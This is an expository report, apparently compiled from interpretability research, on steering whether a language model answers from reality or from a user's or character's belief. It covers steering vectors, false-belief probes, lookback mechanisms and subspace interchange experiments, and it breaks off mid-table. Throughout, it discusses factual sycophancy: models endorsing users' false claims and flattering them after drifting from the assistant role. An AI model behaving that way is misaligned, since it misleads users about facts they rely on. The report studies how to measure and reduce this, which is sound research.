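# Steering which perspective a language model answers from

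## What it means to steer a perspective instead of an answer

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it can do so from many points of view. Given a story, it can report what is true in the story or what a mistaken character believes. In conversation it normally answers as a helpful assistant, but it can also answer as a pirate or as Charles Darwin if asked. Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it, usually by altering the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Most steering research has targeted the content of the answer. A smaller, newer body of work targets the perspective the answer comes from, in the hope of doing less damage to the model's other behaviour.

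Suppose a user writes, "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney. What is it?" The capital is Canberra, but a model that gets this right when the user gives no opinion may still answer "Sydney" here. A content intervention acts on the answer itself. Making the model less likely to say "Sydney" may fix this answer, but the model may then fail when someone asks which city has the Opera House. If the intervention instead makes the model less likely to agree, it may tell a user who says "I think it's Canberra" that they are wrong.

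A frame is the perspective from which the model answers a question, such as reality, a character's belief or the user's belief, and a frame intervention changes which one the model uses. A value is the content that belongs to someone or something within a frame (the word has no moral sense here). In the example, the user's-belief frame holds the value Sydney and the reality frame holds Canberra. A frame intervention would leave both values unchanged and make the model treat "What is it?" as a question about the world. An easy way to check whether it worked is to ask "What do I think the capital is?", to which the model should still answer Sydney.

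Real benchmarks contain very similar pairs of questions. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced one called KaBLE, which asks whether a statement p is true and, after the user has said "I believe that p", whether the user believes p. Models typically make the opposite error from the Sydney case: when asked what the user believes, they answer whether the statement is true. The later journal version tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the newer models (GPT-4o of May 2024 and after) were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. When the believer was a third person such as "Mary", their accuracy fell by only 1.6%. So these models could distinguish a false belief from the facts, but they did so far less reliably when the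 belief was the user's own.

### How steering works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to in turn. The numbers the model computes for a given input are its activations. After the last layer, the model uses the final list to predict the next token. A change to the residual stream at a middle layer therefore affects everything the later layers compute.

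Steering makes such a change on purpose. The experimenter picks a layer, takes the residual stream h at that layer, and adds a fixed list of numbers of the same length:

h' = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, which sets the direction of the push, and α is a number that sets its strength. A negative α pushes the opposite way. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, scaling v to length one and making the addition at every token.

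The usual recipe for v is a difference of means. Collect one set of responses that show the behaviour, S⁺, and another set that show its opposite, S⁻. Record the activations for every response at the chosen layer, average within each set, and subtract:

v = (mean activation over S⁺) − (mean activation over S⁻)

Suppose the lists had three numbers instead of thousands, and averaged (2, 1, 5) for sycophantic answers and (0, 1, 4) for honest ones. Then v is (2, 0, 1), and setting α to −1 changes a stream of (1, 3, 2) to (−1, 3, 1). The middle number doesn't change because it is the same in both averages.

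That small example also shows the weakness of the recipe. Anything the two sets share cancels out, but v includes every difference between them, including unintended ones. If every sycophantic example says yes and every honest one says no, v will contain the difference between yes and no along with any deference to the user, and collecting more examples of the same sort will not remove it. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) makes this point about vectors built by subtracting agreement from disagreement, arguing that some part of them must encode agreement itself.

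The formula works for frames as well as content. If S⁺ and S⁻ differed only in the frame of the question, v would be a frame intervention. Whether an intervention acts on content or frame depends on what it changes inside the model, which the experimenter has to establish by testing, not from the vector's name.

### Where the method came from

The idea that a direction can stand for a concept is older than chatbots. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) traces it to word2vec, an early system that represented words as lists of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen".

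In *Inference-Time Intervention*, the first of three influential papers from 2023, Li, Patel and colleagues (June 2023) reported a gap between what a model's activations contained and what it wrote. They trained simple classifiers, called truth probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of the model LLaMA-7B. On a test built around common misconceptions, probe accuracy exceeded the accuracy of the model's own answers by 40%. They then shifted the activations of the most informative attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens) in the "truthful" direction. On a related model, Alpaca, this raised the score for answers both true and informative from 32.5% to 65.1%. The difference between the average activations for true and false statements gave a better direction than the probe's weights. But stronger shifts also made the model reply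 "I have no comment" more often, which is seldom useful even though it is never false.

In October 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues named the field in *Representation Engineering* and divided it into reading representations and controlling them. They noted that a fixed vector pushes every input in the same direction, whether the user said Sydney or Canberra. One remedy they tried was to run each input under two contrasting prompts and use the difference between the resulting activations as the vector for that input. They also ranked the available evidence. A reading that predicts behaviour shows only a correlation. Stimulating or suppressing the activity shows that it has an effect, removing it shows whether the behaviour needs it, and restoring it afterwards shows whether it is enough to produce the behaviour.

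In December 2023, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues published *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, whose version of the method most sycophancy work now uses as its baseline. They made two copies of each multiple-choice question, one with the sycophantic answer letter attached and one with the other letter, and averaged the differences in the residual stream over many such pairs to get a steering vector. In one demonstration, a user proposes eating nothing but dessert, and the model calls this a great idea when the vector is added but declines to recommend the diet when it is subtracted. Later work has built vectors for single character traits (persona vectors) and for whole characters. Steering requires access to a model's internals, so nearly all steering work uses openly released models, which are weaker than the best commercial ones.

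### Sycophancy and persona drift

Perspective matters in practice because of two unwanted behaviours. Sycophancy is an excessive tendency to go along with the user's preferences or beliefs. Factual sycophancy is narrower and easier to test: a model endorses a user's false claim that it would reject if asked neutrally. The neutral question is essential because it separates sycophancy from ordinary error. A model that says Australia's capital is Sydney regardless of who asks is mistaken about geography. Zou and colleagues similarly distinguish a truthful model, which avoids false statements, from an honest one, which asserts what it believes.

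Nobody can recognise factual sycophancy from the reply alone. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) illustrates this with pairs of test exchanges in which the user states a true value in one and a false value in the other, and the assistant gives the same reply to both, such as "Yes, that's right". Only the exchange with the false value counts as sycophantic. An intervention that acts on the words of agreement cannot distinguish the two.

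Persona drift is a model's gradual departure from its default assistant role during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe how the first stage of training leaves a model able to play many characters, and later stages teach it to play one, the helpful Assistant. They found that coding and how-to questions keep models in that role, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own workings pull them out of it, sometimes into harmful behaviour. They track drift with a direction in the activations that measures how Assistant-like the model currently is. A model that has drifted may flatter its user, and an observer who sees only one reply could mistake this for sycophancy. The Sydney error, however, can occur without drift, even in the first reply from a model in its usual role.

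### Whose belief, whose voice, whose word

Researchers use "perspective" for several things, and a good deal of confusion follows from treating them as one.

Steering a perspective sometimes means changing whose belief the answer reports. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, study this with very short stories. In one, Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red, and the model must correctly answer both what colour Anna thinks it is and what colour it is. Nobody is trying to persuade the model of anything, and it isn't playing a character. They trace the choice between Anna's belief and reality to a few internal directions at the question, separate from the directions that hold the colour.

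Sometimes a perspective is the character the model is playing, which this report calls the role. A model playing a schoolboy who is bad at geography might name Sydney as Australia's capital even though no user has mentioned it. The model may or may not also come to represent Sydney as the true answer. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between merely playing a role and having "realized" it.

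Sometimes perspective means whose testimony the model gives weight to. Suppose the user claims that Australia's capital is Sydney, but an atlas pasted into the conversation gives Canberra. The assistant is speaking about the world whichever source it follows, and perspective here is how far each source moves its answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) study perspective in this sense in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. In-context updating is their term for a model revising its answer because of information supplied in the conversation, which users usually want.

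Evidence about one of these is not yet evidence about another. In the story about Anna, the text states both colours, so changing the frame means choosing between them. In the Sydney question, the text states only the wrong answer. The model has to recall Canberra from training, and an intervention that works on the story about Anna might not make it do so. Kelkar and colleagues test a vector that moves a model towards the role of a skeptic. If the vector lowers agreement with users, that may be because skeptics tend to object, rather than because the model has stopped interpreting questions from the user's perspective. The same internal machinery might serve belief reports, roles and testimony, but someone would have to show this, ideally by testing an intervention built for one on the others.

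### What "more cleanly" would have to mean

Frame interventions are supposed to control sycophancy and drift with better specificity than content interventions, meaning that they change the unwanted behaviour more and the behaviour worth keeping less. Testing this claim requires measuring both changes.

The effect on the target must be large to begin with, because an intervention that does almost nothing will also have few side effects. When Panickssery and colleagues subtracted their sycophancy vector in Llama 2 13B, the average probability of the sycophantic multiple-choice answer fell from 0.63 to 0.56. Adding the vector should have raised the probability, but lowered it to 0.60. The vector had clearer effects on free-form answers from the smaller 7B model, but these multiple-choice figures are a weak basis for calling any direction "the" sycophancy direction. It also helps to compare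 a vector with random ones at the same strength, as Kelkar and colleagues do, because some models change their answers under almost any intervention.

Steering a model away from sycophancy should not stop it from agreeing with users who are right. Buchan tests this by having the user assert both sides of a topic, once that the Earth is flat and once that it is round, and measuring agreement with each. If the test used only the flat-Earth version, a vector that suppresses all agreement would look precise, because the model was already rejecting that claim. The model should also still respond to good evidence. If it gets Australia's capital wrong, for example, it should change its answer when the user pastes in the encyclopedia entry. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that methods against sycophancy should preserve this ability to update. Its materials include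 short factual notes that give a model a proper reason to accept an answer, with each sentence supported by a quotation from Wikipedia.

Steering a model toward one perspective should leave it able to report the other. After the model has learned to answer "Canberra" to the question about the world, it must still answer "Sydney" to the question about the user. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested this starting from the opposite error. Their models tended to deny that a user held a false belief, so they reduced the attention from the answer to the claim and then asked both questions. On false claims, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy about what the user believed rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy about whether the claim was true fell from 83% to 80%. This is roughly what a clean intervention should do, but it happened in one model out of ten. The other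 nine showed small, mixed or no effects.

Steering should also leave general capabilities intact, and this needs testing. Panickssery and colleagues checked their vectors on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, and concluded that steering made no significant difference. But subtracting their sycophancy vector, as one would to reduce sycophancy, lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 0.63 to 0.58, while adding it raised the probability to 0.64. Kelkar and colleagues say they did not test general capability.

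Finally, the effect should transfer to wordings that were not used to build the intervention. Nguyen and Salim found that models' accuracy can depend heavily on the verb. They asked ten models to confirm a user's belief, phrased in 18 ways, and compared accuracy on true and false claims. With "I believe", the models did 28 points better when the claim was true. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points, and with "I seriously doubt", they did 14 points better when the claim was false. An intervention tuned on "I think the capital is Sydney" could therefore fail on "I'm certain it's Sydney", and we would only find out by testing it. Some encouraging evidence comes from Panickssery and colleagues, whose vectors were built from multiple-choice questions and still worked on free-form ones, whereas fine-tuning the model on the same sycophancy questions did not carry over.

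Similar demands apply to persona drift. A model should hold its default role through a long and upsetting conversation, but still be able to play a pirate when a user asks. An intervention that stops drift by making every other role unavailable is too blunt, like a vector that suppresses all agreement.

### What the rival accounts predict

Which intervention should work best depends on why the model says "Sydney." On the wrong-frame account, the model has both values available, and the question about the world brings out the one that belongs to the user's belief. On the agreement account, something pushes the model to side with the user. The usual explanation is that training on human preferences rewards agreement, because people rate affirming answers more highly. Shapira and colleagues defend a third account, on which the model treats the user's assertion as evidence but gives it more weight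 than a bare assertion deserves. Treating assertions as evidence would then be useful, and the model's only error would be the amount of weight.

The accounts make different predictions about variations on the example.

| Variation | Wrong frame read | General push to agree | Too much trust in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour, and not the user, says "Sydney" | Error mostly goes away, if the slip is specific to the user's belief | Error mostly goes away, since the user has taken no side | Error persists, depending on how credible the neighbour seems |
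| The source of the claim has a better track record | No particular change | No particular change | More answers of "Sydney" |
| The user will never see the answer | No change | Fewer answers of "Sydney", if agreement is a bid for approval | No change |
| The user says "Canberra", and the experimenter has steered against the supposed cause | Agreement survives | Agreement falls too | Agreement survives where the model already had the answer, and weakens where it needed telling |

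The row on track records is probably the most useful for telling excess trust from a misread frame. Excess trust should cause more error as the source becomes more reliable, but a misread frame gives no reason for that. The neighbour's claim is a weaker test, because a loose version of the wrong-frame account would also predict that the claim does harm. In that version, any belief mentioned in the conversation can affect an answer about the world.

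The effect of steering depends on why the model is sycophantic. If the model reads the wrong frame, a frame intervention is the natural remedy and should have few side effects. If there is a general push to agree, a vector against agreement will reduce sycophancy, but how much honest agreement it also removes depends on whether the two are separable inside the model. Buchan lists three possibilities: steering could lower only sycophantic agreement, lower both kinds equally, or lower both by different amounts. If the model trusts users too much, switching frames may achieve very little, because the model is already answering about the world and has let the user change its answer. Reducing its trust in what users say would help, but it would also give less weight to the user with the encyclopedia entry.

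These accounts can all be partly true, in proportions that differ between models. The KaBLE results are evidence against agreement as a complete explanation. When a user says "I believe that p" and asks "Do I believe that p?", the agreeable answer and the correct answer are both yes, but models often say no because p is false. Models evidently do mix up frames, but in this test they answer from the facts when asked about the user's belief. The wrong-frame account of the Sydney answer requires the opposite error, in which the model answers from the user's belief when asked about the facts.

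## How models keep one character's belief apart from another's

The wrong-frame account requires a model to represent the believed value and the real one at once. Short stories are a good way to test this because the experimenter decides what each character has seen. Since 2024, several groups have recorded models' activations during such stories and found information about more than one character's belief. They could also change whose belief the model reported by editing the activations.

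### False-belief tests and their shortcuts

The stories come from developmental psychology. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child then has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. Psychologists call this a false-belief test. It tests theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people.

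Researchers disagree about whether language models pass false-belief tests by tracking what each character believes. As Steele and colleagues recount, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT models solved standard versions about as often as young children, but Tomer Ullman found that their accuracy fell sharply when the tasks were altered in ways that would not change a person's answer. A model may pass because the Sally-Anne story appeared many times in its training data. It may also repeat whichever place or colour the text mentioned last, or copy the only candidate answer in the text.

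Steele and colleagues measured how much these shortcuts can hide. In one set of stories, two characters paint a cup different colours and an observer sees only one of them do it. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, named the colour the observer had seen 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on which painter acted last. On nested questions (what does Anna think Ben thinks?), a 3B model scored 94% when the text mentioned one colour but 28% when it mentioned two, well below the 50% expected from guessing between them. The remedy, which the studies below apply unevenly, is to randomise the order of events and include both values in the text.

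### Two beliefs in the same activations

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for both beliefs inside Mistral-7B, a fairly small open model. They used template-based stories from BigToM. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement about the milk and labelled it once by the facts and once by Noor's belief.

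| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True in fact? | True according to Noor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

They trained two linear probes on each attention head, one to predict the factual label, which they call the oracle's perspective, and one to predict Noor's belief. The oracle probes were accurate on many heads. Most of the probes for Noor's belief did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

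The lower result, 80%, is the more informative one. In these stories the oracle's label depends only on whether the statement names the new milk, while Noor's also depends on whether she saw the swap, and neither fact alone predicts hers. A linear probe cannot compute this combination from activations that represent the two facts separately, so the model must have partly combined them already.

To test whether the model uses this information, Zhu and colleagues picked the heads with the best probes and shifted their activations along various directions while the model answered two-option questions about what the character believes. The table gives the share of correct answers. "Both" is the share of scenarios in which the model answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly.

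| Direction of the push | Mistral-7B: true belief / false belief / both | DeepSeek-7B: true belief / false belief / both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 / 0.33 / 0.31 | 0.73 / 0.47 / 0.37 |
| Random | 0.97 / 0.33 / 0.32 | 0.72 / 0.49 / 0.40 |
| Towards "true for the character" | 0.96 / 0.30 / 0.29 | 0.73 / 0.50 / 0.42 |
| Away from "true in fact" | 0.84 / 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.65 / 0.46 / 0.44 |
| Towards "true for the character, false in fact" | 0.85 / 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.63 / 0.74 / 0.38 |

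Without steering, Mistral did worse than guessing on false-belief stories because it tended to answer from the facts. Steering it towards "true for the character" did not help, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that the oracle signal, which tracks what is true in fact, may have overpowered the steering. The direction that worked best came from a probe that sorted statements into four groups, by whether they were true for the character and whether they were true in fact. Steering along it doubled Mistral's accuracy on false-belief stories but lowered its accuracy on true-belief stories by ten points.

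Steering hurts performance on true-belief stories because, when Noor sees the swap, no statement is true for her and false in fact, so the push favours a combination that cannot occur. A blanket preference for the old milk would also help with false-belief stories and hurt with true-belief ones, but the "both" figure helps to rule that out. In Mistral it rose from 0.31 to 0.58, so steering did more than trade one error for another. In DeepSeek it rose by one point, so steering mostly traded errors on false-belief stories for errors on true-belief ones.

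The directions also worked on related questions, with a similar tradeoff. When Mistral had to infer a character's belief from the character's actions, a direction taken from the original task raised false-belief accuracy from 0.22 to 0.38 but lowered true-belief accuracy from 0.91 to 0.73.

### Brittle representations and their repair

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended the probing to 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models, using the residual stream instead of single heads. The oracle probe reached 95% accuracy even in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. The character's belief became readable later, in the middle layers, and less reliably, with accuracy of about 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B. Probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance, so the original probes had not simply memorised their examples.

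The researchers then changed the prompts without changing the character's final belief. They inserted ten random tokens, added an irrelevant statement from another story, specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, or spelled out what the character had believed at the start. Only spelling out the initial belief made the final belief easier to read. The other changes generally made it harder, including the clarification about time, which the researchers had expected to help. The oracle probe's accuracy, which measures how well what is true in the story can be read, stayed at about 95% or above throughout. Changes to the prompt therefore affect a model's representation of what is true in a story much less than its representation of what a character believes.

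Bortoletto and colleagues used the steering method of Panickssery and colleagues to correct wrong answers, with right and wrong completions as the contrasting pairs. Llama-2-13B-chat's false-belief accuracy rose from 56% to 94%, and the share of scenarios in which it answered both versions correctly rose from 47% to 91%. They measured these gains on ordinary BigToM questions, not on the altered prompts, so the results don't show whether steering also made the representations less brittle.

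Bortoletto and colleagues' description of the vector as only changing perspective is also doubtful. In the same model, the vector raised accuracy on true-belief stories from 84% to 97%. In those stories the character's belief matches the facts, so changing perspective cannot correct a wrong answer. The vector must also do something more general, such as helping the model choose the completion that fits the story.

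### The lookback, step by step

Probes and steering vectors don't show how the model finds the right belief. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked this out for simple stories, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, and "unknown" when asked what he believes the cup contains.

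They mainly used interchange interventions, in which they ran the model on two inputs, copied part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checked how the answer changed. The results support the following sequence.

1. The model marks each character, container and drink with its order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee the second. The marks for characters and containers are present at their own tokens in layers 20 to 34.
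2. In layers 33 to 38, the token "beer" carries the marks for Bob and the bottle alongside its own. Together they work like a label on a drawer: first character, first container, first drink.
3. The question names Bob and the bottle, and by layer 34 the model has copied their marks to the last token of the prompt. Attention matches these marks to the label at "beer" and brings back the drink's mark.
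4. From layer 34 to layer 52, the last token holds the mark for "first drink" but not yet the word.
5. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses that mark to look back once more, and this time it fetches the word "beer".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. The copy of the marks at the last token acts as a pointer, the matching copy at the earlier token is the address, and the information the model retrieves is the payload.

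The best evidence for the two separate retrievals comes from copying the last token's state from one run into another. Suppose the first drink in the original story is beer and the second is coffee, and the question is about Carla's cup, which holds the coffee. In another version of the story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. Copying the state from this version into the original run after layer 56 changes the answer to "tea", as expected if the copied state contains the word itself. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changes the answer to "beer", which is wrong in both runs and would be odd on any simpler account. At those layers, the copied state tells the model to retrieve the first drink, which is beer in the original story.

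The model uses another lookback when the story says that one character can see another. If the story adds, "Bob can observe Carla's actions," the correct answer to what Bob thinks is in the cup changes from "unknown" to "coffee." Prakash and colleagues took a story in which Bob could not see Carla and copied in internal states from one in which he could. Copying the state at the visibility sentence changed the model's answer to "coffee" in layers 10 to 23, and copying the state at the question and answer tokens did so after layer 31. Between those layers, the answer changed only when they copied both. A lookback predicts this, because changing only the pointer or only the address leaves the two mismatched. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the payload is Carla's order mark, which would let the model look up what she knows when answering about Bob, but stories with two characters cannot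 settle this.

The same sequence appeared in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. Preliminary evidence for it also appeared in BigToM, at similar layers of Llama-3-70B, but the information was in different directions of the residual stream. A steering edit fitted to one set of stories may therefore miss the corresponding directions in another.

The Bob and Carla stories leave out the most important case for sycophancy, in which a character believes something false. Every belief in the stories is either correct or missing, so the model never has to choose between what Bob thinks and the truth. The experiments show how a model finds the drink that goes with Bob and the bottle, but they provide less evidence about how it would keep his mistaken belief separate from the facts.

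### Belief heads and a switch that uses them

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) study conflicts between belief and fact in *Mechanist*. Mechanist is an AI system that forms hypotheses about how models work and runs experiments to test them. In one example, James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. A PB ("personal belief") question asks where the final is in reality, and tests whether the model keeps to the fact. "Personal" here refers to the model's belief, not James's. An AB ("attributed belief") question asks where James thinks the final is. In another version, the user holds the false belief. This is close to the Sydney question, except that the words "in reality" make the frame explicit.

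Mechanist ranked attention heads by how sensitive the model's score for the right answer was to their parameters, then switched off the highest-ranked ones. In Pythia-1B, switching off one head in layer 4 cut AB accuracy from 0.86 to 0.34 but PB accuracy only from 0.78 to 0.71. Switching off three later heads cut PB accuracy from 0.78 to 0.21. In both cases the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, and switching off random heads had little effect.

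Wang and colleagues conclude that models develop separable heads for the two tasks. But turning off the three PB heads raised AB accuracy to 1.00, so without them the model gave James's answer far more often whichever question it faced. The PB heads may select the reality frame, or they may just strengthen facts recalled from training relative to words in the prompt.

The question templates cannot distinguish these readings. The prompt contains Los Angeles but not New Jersey, so the model can copy the answer to every AB question but must recall the answer to every PB question. The AB head could therefore be a copying head, a shortcut that Steele and colleagues block by putting both values in the text. Pythia-1B also learned the AB task early in training and the PB task later and more gradually, as one might expect if copying is easier.

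The intervention built on these heads starts with a small classifier, which reads the model's activations and estimates whether the prompt is a PB question, an AB question or a plain question about the world. It then multiplies the output of the matching heads by

α = 1 + p(α_max − 1)

where p is the estimated probability of that question type and α_max is the largest permitted boost. If α_max were 3 and the classifier were 90% sure of an AB question, the AB head's output would grow 2.8 times. When a plain question seems more likely than not, nothing changes.

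On facts that were not in the classifier's training data, the intervention raised accuracy by a net 15.3 points for Pythia-410M, 8.8 for Pythia-1B and 3.5 for Pythia-2.8B. A prompt hint telling the model whether to answer from the facts or from the person's belief raised it by 1.6, 3.1 and 0.1 points, respectively. The intervention made at most 1.4% of previously correct answers wrong. The design is attractive because it strengthens whichever answer the question requires instead of pushing every answer the same way.

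The margin over the hint is less impressive than it looks. Small Pythia models were not trained to follow instructions, so a hint is a weak baseline. Wang and colleagues list only one template for each type of question, so the classifier could have learned to recognise phrases such as "in reality" and might fail on other wordings. The largest gain also came in Pythia-410M, where Mechanist had found no cleanly localised heads, so that gain did not come from a neat pair of belief mechanisms.

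Wang and colleagues also gave a multiple-choice version to larger commercial models. GPT-5.4 answered according to the facts every time despite a conflicting belief in the prompt, but reported the belief correctly only 49% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored almost 100% and 55% on the same two tasks. These results agree with the KaBLE results and suggest that merely including a false belief in the prompt does not make such models answer factual questions incorrectly.

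### What decoding and head edits leave open

Steele and colleagues describe two ways a model might report Anna's belief that a cup is blue. It might store a tagged value, "blue, and it's Anna's belief", or it might store "blue" without an owner and select separately whose value to report. A frame intervention in the strict sense is possible only if the model does something like the second, because if each value is stored inseparably from its owner, changing the owner also changes the value.

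Successful decoding is consistent with both possibilities. The probes of Zhu and colleagues predict whether a statement is true for Noor, and that label already combines her perspective with a particular milk. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, combine perspective and belief more explicitly. They applied the same probe-and-steer approach to models shown characters moving around a grid of rooms, and counted an example as correct only if it had both the right perspective and the right belief. Pushing activations towards "correct" improved the models' answers, but this design could not show which of the two had helped.

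Editing heads shows that they affect the answer, but not how. If boosting a head makes a model say "Los Angeles", the output doesn't show whether the head selected James's perspective or made the words "Los Angeles" more likely.

Telling these apart takes an experiment in which they predict different answers, like the one that produced "beer". Suppose that in one story Anna believes the cup is blue when it is really red, and that a second story has a green and a yellow cup. The experimenter asks the model about Anna's belief in the first story and about reality in the second, then copies the suspected frame signal from the second run into the first. If the signal carries only the frame, the model should switch from "blue" to "red", the real colour in the first story. If the signal also carries a value, the copy should bring over the second story's colour too. Steele and colleagues' evidence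 for a shared value slot and a separate router rests on interventions of this kind.

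## Switching whose view is read without changing what it says

Two papers from July 2026 report experiments of this kind. Steele and colleagues study one character's belief, and *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) extends the work to paintings, memories and hypothetical situations. They are the most direct evidence so far that an experimenter can change the frame of an answer without changing any value. But the models are small and the stories very simple, which limits what the results imply about sycophancy.

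A typical story reads, "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The researchers randomise the order of the two sentences and add an unfinished one for the model to complete. After "Anna thinks the cup is" the right word is "blue", and after "In fact the cup is" it is "red". When the unfinished sentence was just "The cup is", which doesn't specify Anna's belief or reality, the models gave the real colour 75% to 100% of the time.

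The main experiments use Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, mostly as base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. Base models tend to repeat the last colour in the text, so the researchers first give them a few solved examples. The examples use different verbs and sentence forms from the test stories, so that a model can't succeed by copying their pattern.

### Learning what to copy

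In an interchange intervention, the experimenter must choose which part of the model's state to copy. Copying the whole residual stream at a token transfers everything the model has computed there, including both the frame and the colour. Copying single numbers usually transfers too little, because one concept tends to span many of them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), a method that learns which part to copy.

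They illustrate it with a tiny network that outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. Inside, the network computes two numbers, each a mixture of the two inputs, and outputs "true" if their sum is more than 1.8. For the inputs (0, 1), the numbers are −0.34 and 0.94, which sum to 0.60, so the output is "false". For (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, so the output is "true".

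Suppose we want to change only the first input from 0 to 1 by copying something from the second run into the first. If we copy the first internal number, the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the output is still "false", so the network does not store its first input in that number. The network computes its two internal numbers by rotating the inputs through 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and redo the rotation, the total is 1.88 and the output changes to "true". The network therefore stores the first input separately from the second, but along a direction that involves both numbers.

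In a language model, copying along k learned directions changes the residual stream as follows:

h' = h + RRᵀ(s − h)

Here h is the stream in the run under test, s is the stream in the donor run, and the columns of R are k perpendicular directions of length one. These directions define a subspace of rank k. The formula takes the difference between the two streams, keeps only the part that lies along the learned directions, and adds it to h. DAS freezes the model's parameters and trains only R, using many pairs of inputs, to make the intended answer more likely.

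For example, suppose Anna believes the cup is blue in one story and red in the donor story. If copying a few directions from the donor changes the answer to "red", and this also works on stories outside the training set, those directions control the value.

### One slot for both colours

Steele and colleagues trained a subspace to control the model's answer about the colour Anna believes she would find, then used it on the question about the real colour. Copying into this subspace changed both answers by nearly the same amount. If the model stored beliefs and facts separately, the copying should have changed only the answer about Anna's belief.

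The learned subspace's effect on the other question was 0.95 in Qwen2.5-14B and 0.89 in Mistral-7B, on a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the learned subspace's effect on its own question. In OLMo-2-7B it was 0.89 from belief to reality and 0.85 from reality to belief. This shared subspace is the value slot. The transfer between questions also held at five layers of the 7B Qwen model, and when the stories were about materials instead of colours.

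A story can also leave Anna's belief unstated, so the model has to infer it from what she saw, using the lookback that Prakash and colleagues described. Steele and colleagues trained one subspace on stated beliefs and another on inferred ones, and in the base models each controlled the other kind of belief at 0.74 to 0.97 of its own range. This would matter for sycophancy, because users often imply an opinion without stating it. The overlap was less even in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the two instruction-tuned models, where the subspace for stated beliefs controlled inferred ones at only 0.47, while the subspace for inferred beliefs controlled stated ones at 0.89.

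The model's activations at the word "blue" still carry information about whose colour it is. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe on the colour word distinguished belief sentences from reality sentences with 100% accuracy in layers 1 to 28. The directions that control the answer don't depend on this information, but some other part of the model might use it, and switching the frame at the question would not necessarily affect that part.

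### Switching the frame at the question

To find the router, the researchers moved the intervention to the last token of the question and chose a donor about a different object in a different colour, such as "Anna believes the bowl is green". Suppose that in the test story Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is actually red, and the model is about to answer "red". Copying the donor's colour would change the answer to "green", while copying its frame would change it to "blue", which does not appear in the donor.

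Copying the belief frame switched the model's answer to the story's own believed colour, and copying the reality frame switched it from the believed colour to the real one. Both switches worked in 100% of cases in every model, with 90 test stories per model, and no model answered with the donor's colour. A router trained on "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", though the researchers tested this only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

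The belief router and the reality router are different subspaces, and neither substitutes well for the other. In the main results, the wrong router recovered at most 0.16 of the right one's effect, in Qwen2.5-14B, and the figures for Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B were 0.00 and 0.01. The paper's text gives slightly higher maxima, 0.20 for the main models and 0.28 with further Qwen models included, but both are below the limit of 0.30 that the researchers set before testing Mistral and OLMo. Pushing a model away from the belief frame may therefore not be the same as pushing it towards reality.

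Copying a router into a run shows what the router can do, but the model might not depend on it normally. The researchers therefore also removed each router from ordinary runs and measured how often the model still gave the right colour.

| Model | Question | Accuracy before | After removing the matching router |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Anna's belief | 0.956 | 0.000 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Reality | 1.000 | 0.022 |
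| Qwen2.5-7B | Anna's belief | 0.60 | 0.00 |
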